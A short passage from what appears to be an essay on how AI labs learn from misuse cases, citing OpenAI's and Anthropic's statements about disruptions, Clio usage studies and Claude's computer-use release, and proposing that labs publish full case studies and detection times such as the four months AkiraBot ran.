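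There is some evidence that labs use cases this way. OpenAI says its safety teams use what they learn from disruptions to improve threat modelling, detection, policies and model behaviour. Anthropic passes evidence of rule-breaking from its usage studies to its Safeguards team. In October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on the resulting conversations and, according to Tamkin and colleagues, used the findings to refine its safety measures.

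These statements come from the companies and are quite general. Publishing one full case, with the old brief, the new one and what the testers found with each, would be more convincing. A lab could also report how long each kind of misuse ran before anyone caught it. AkiraBot ran for at least four months. If the next campaign like it lasted three weeks, that would be fairly good evidence that somebody had learned from the first.
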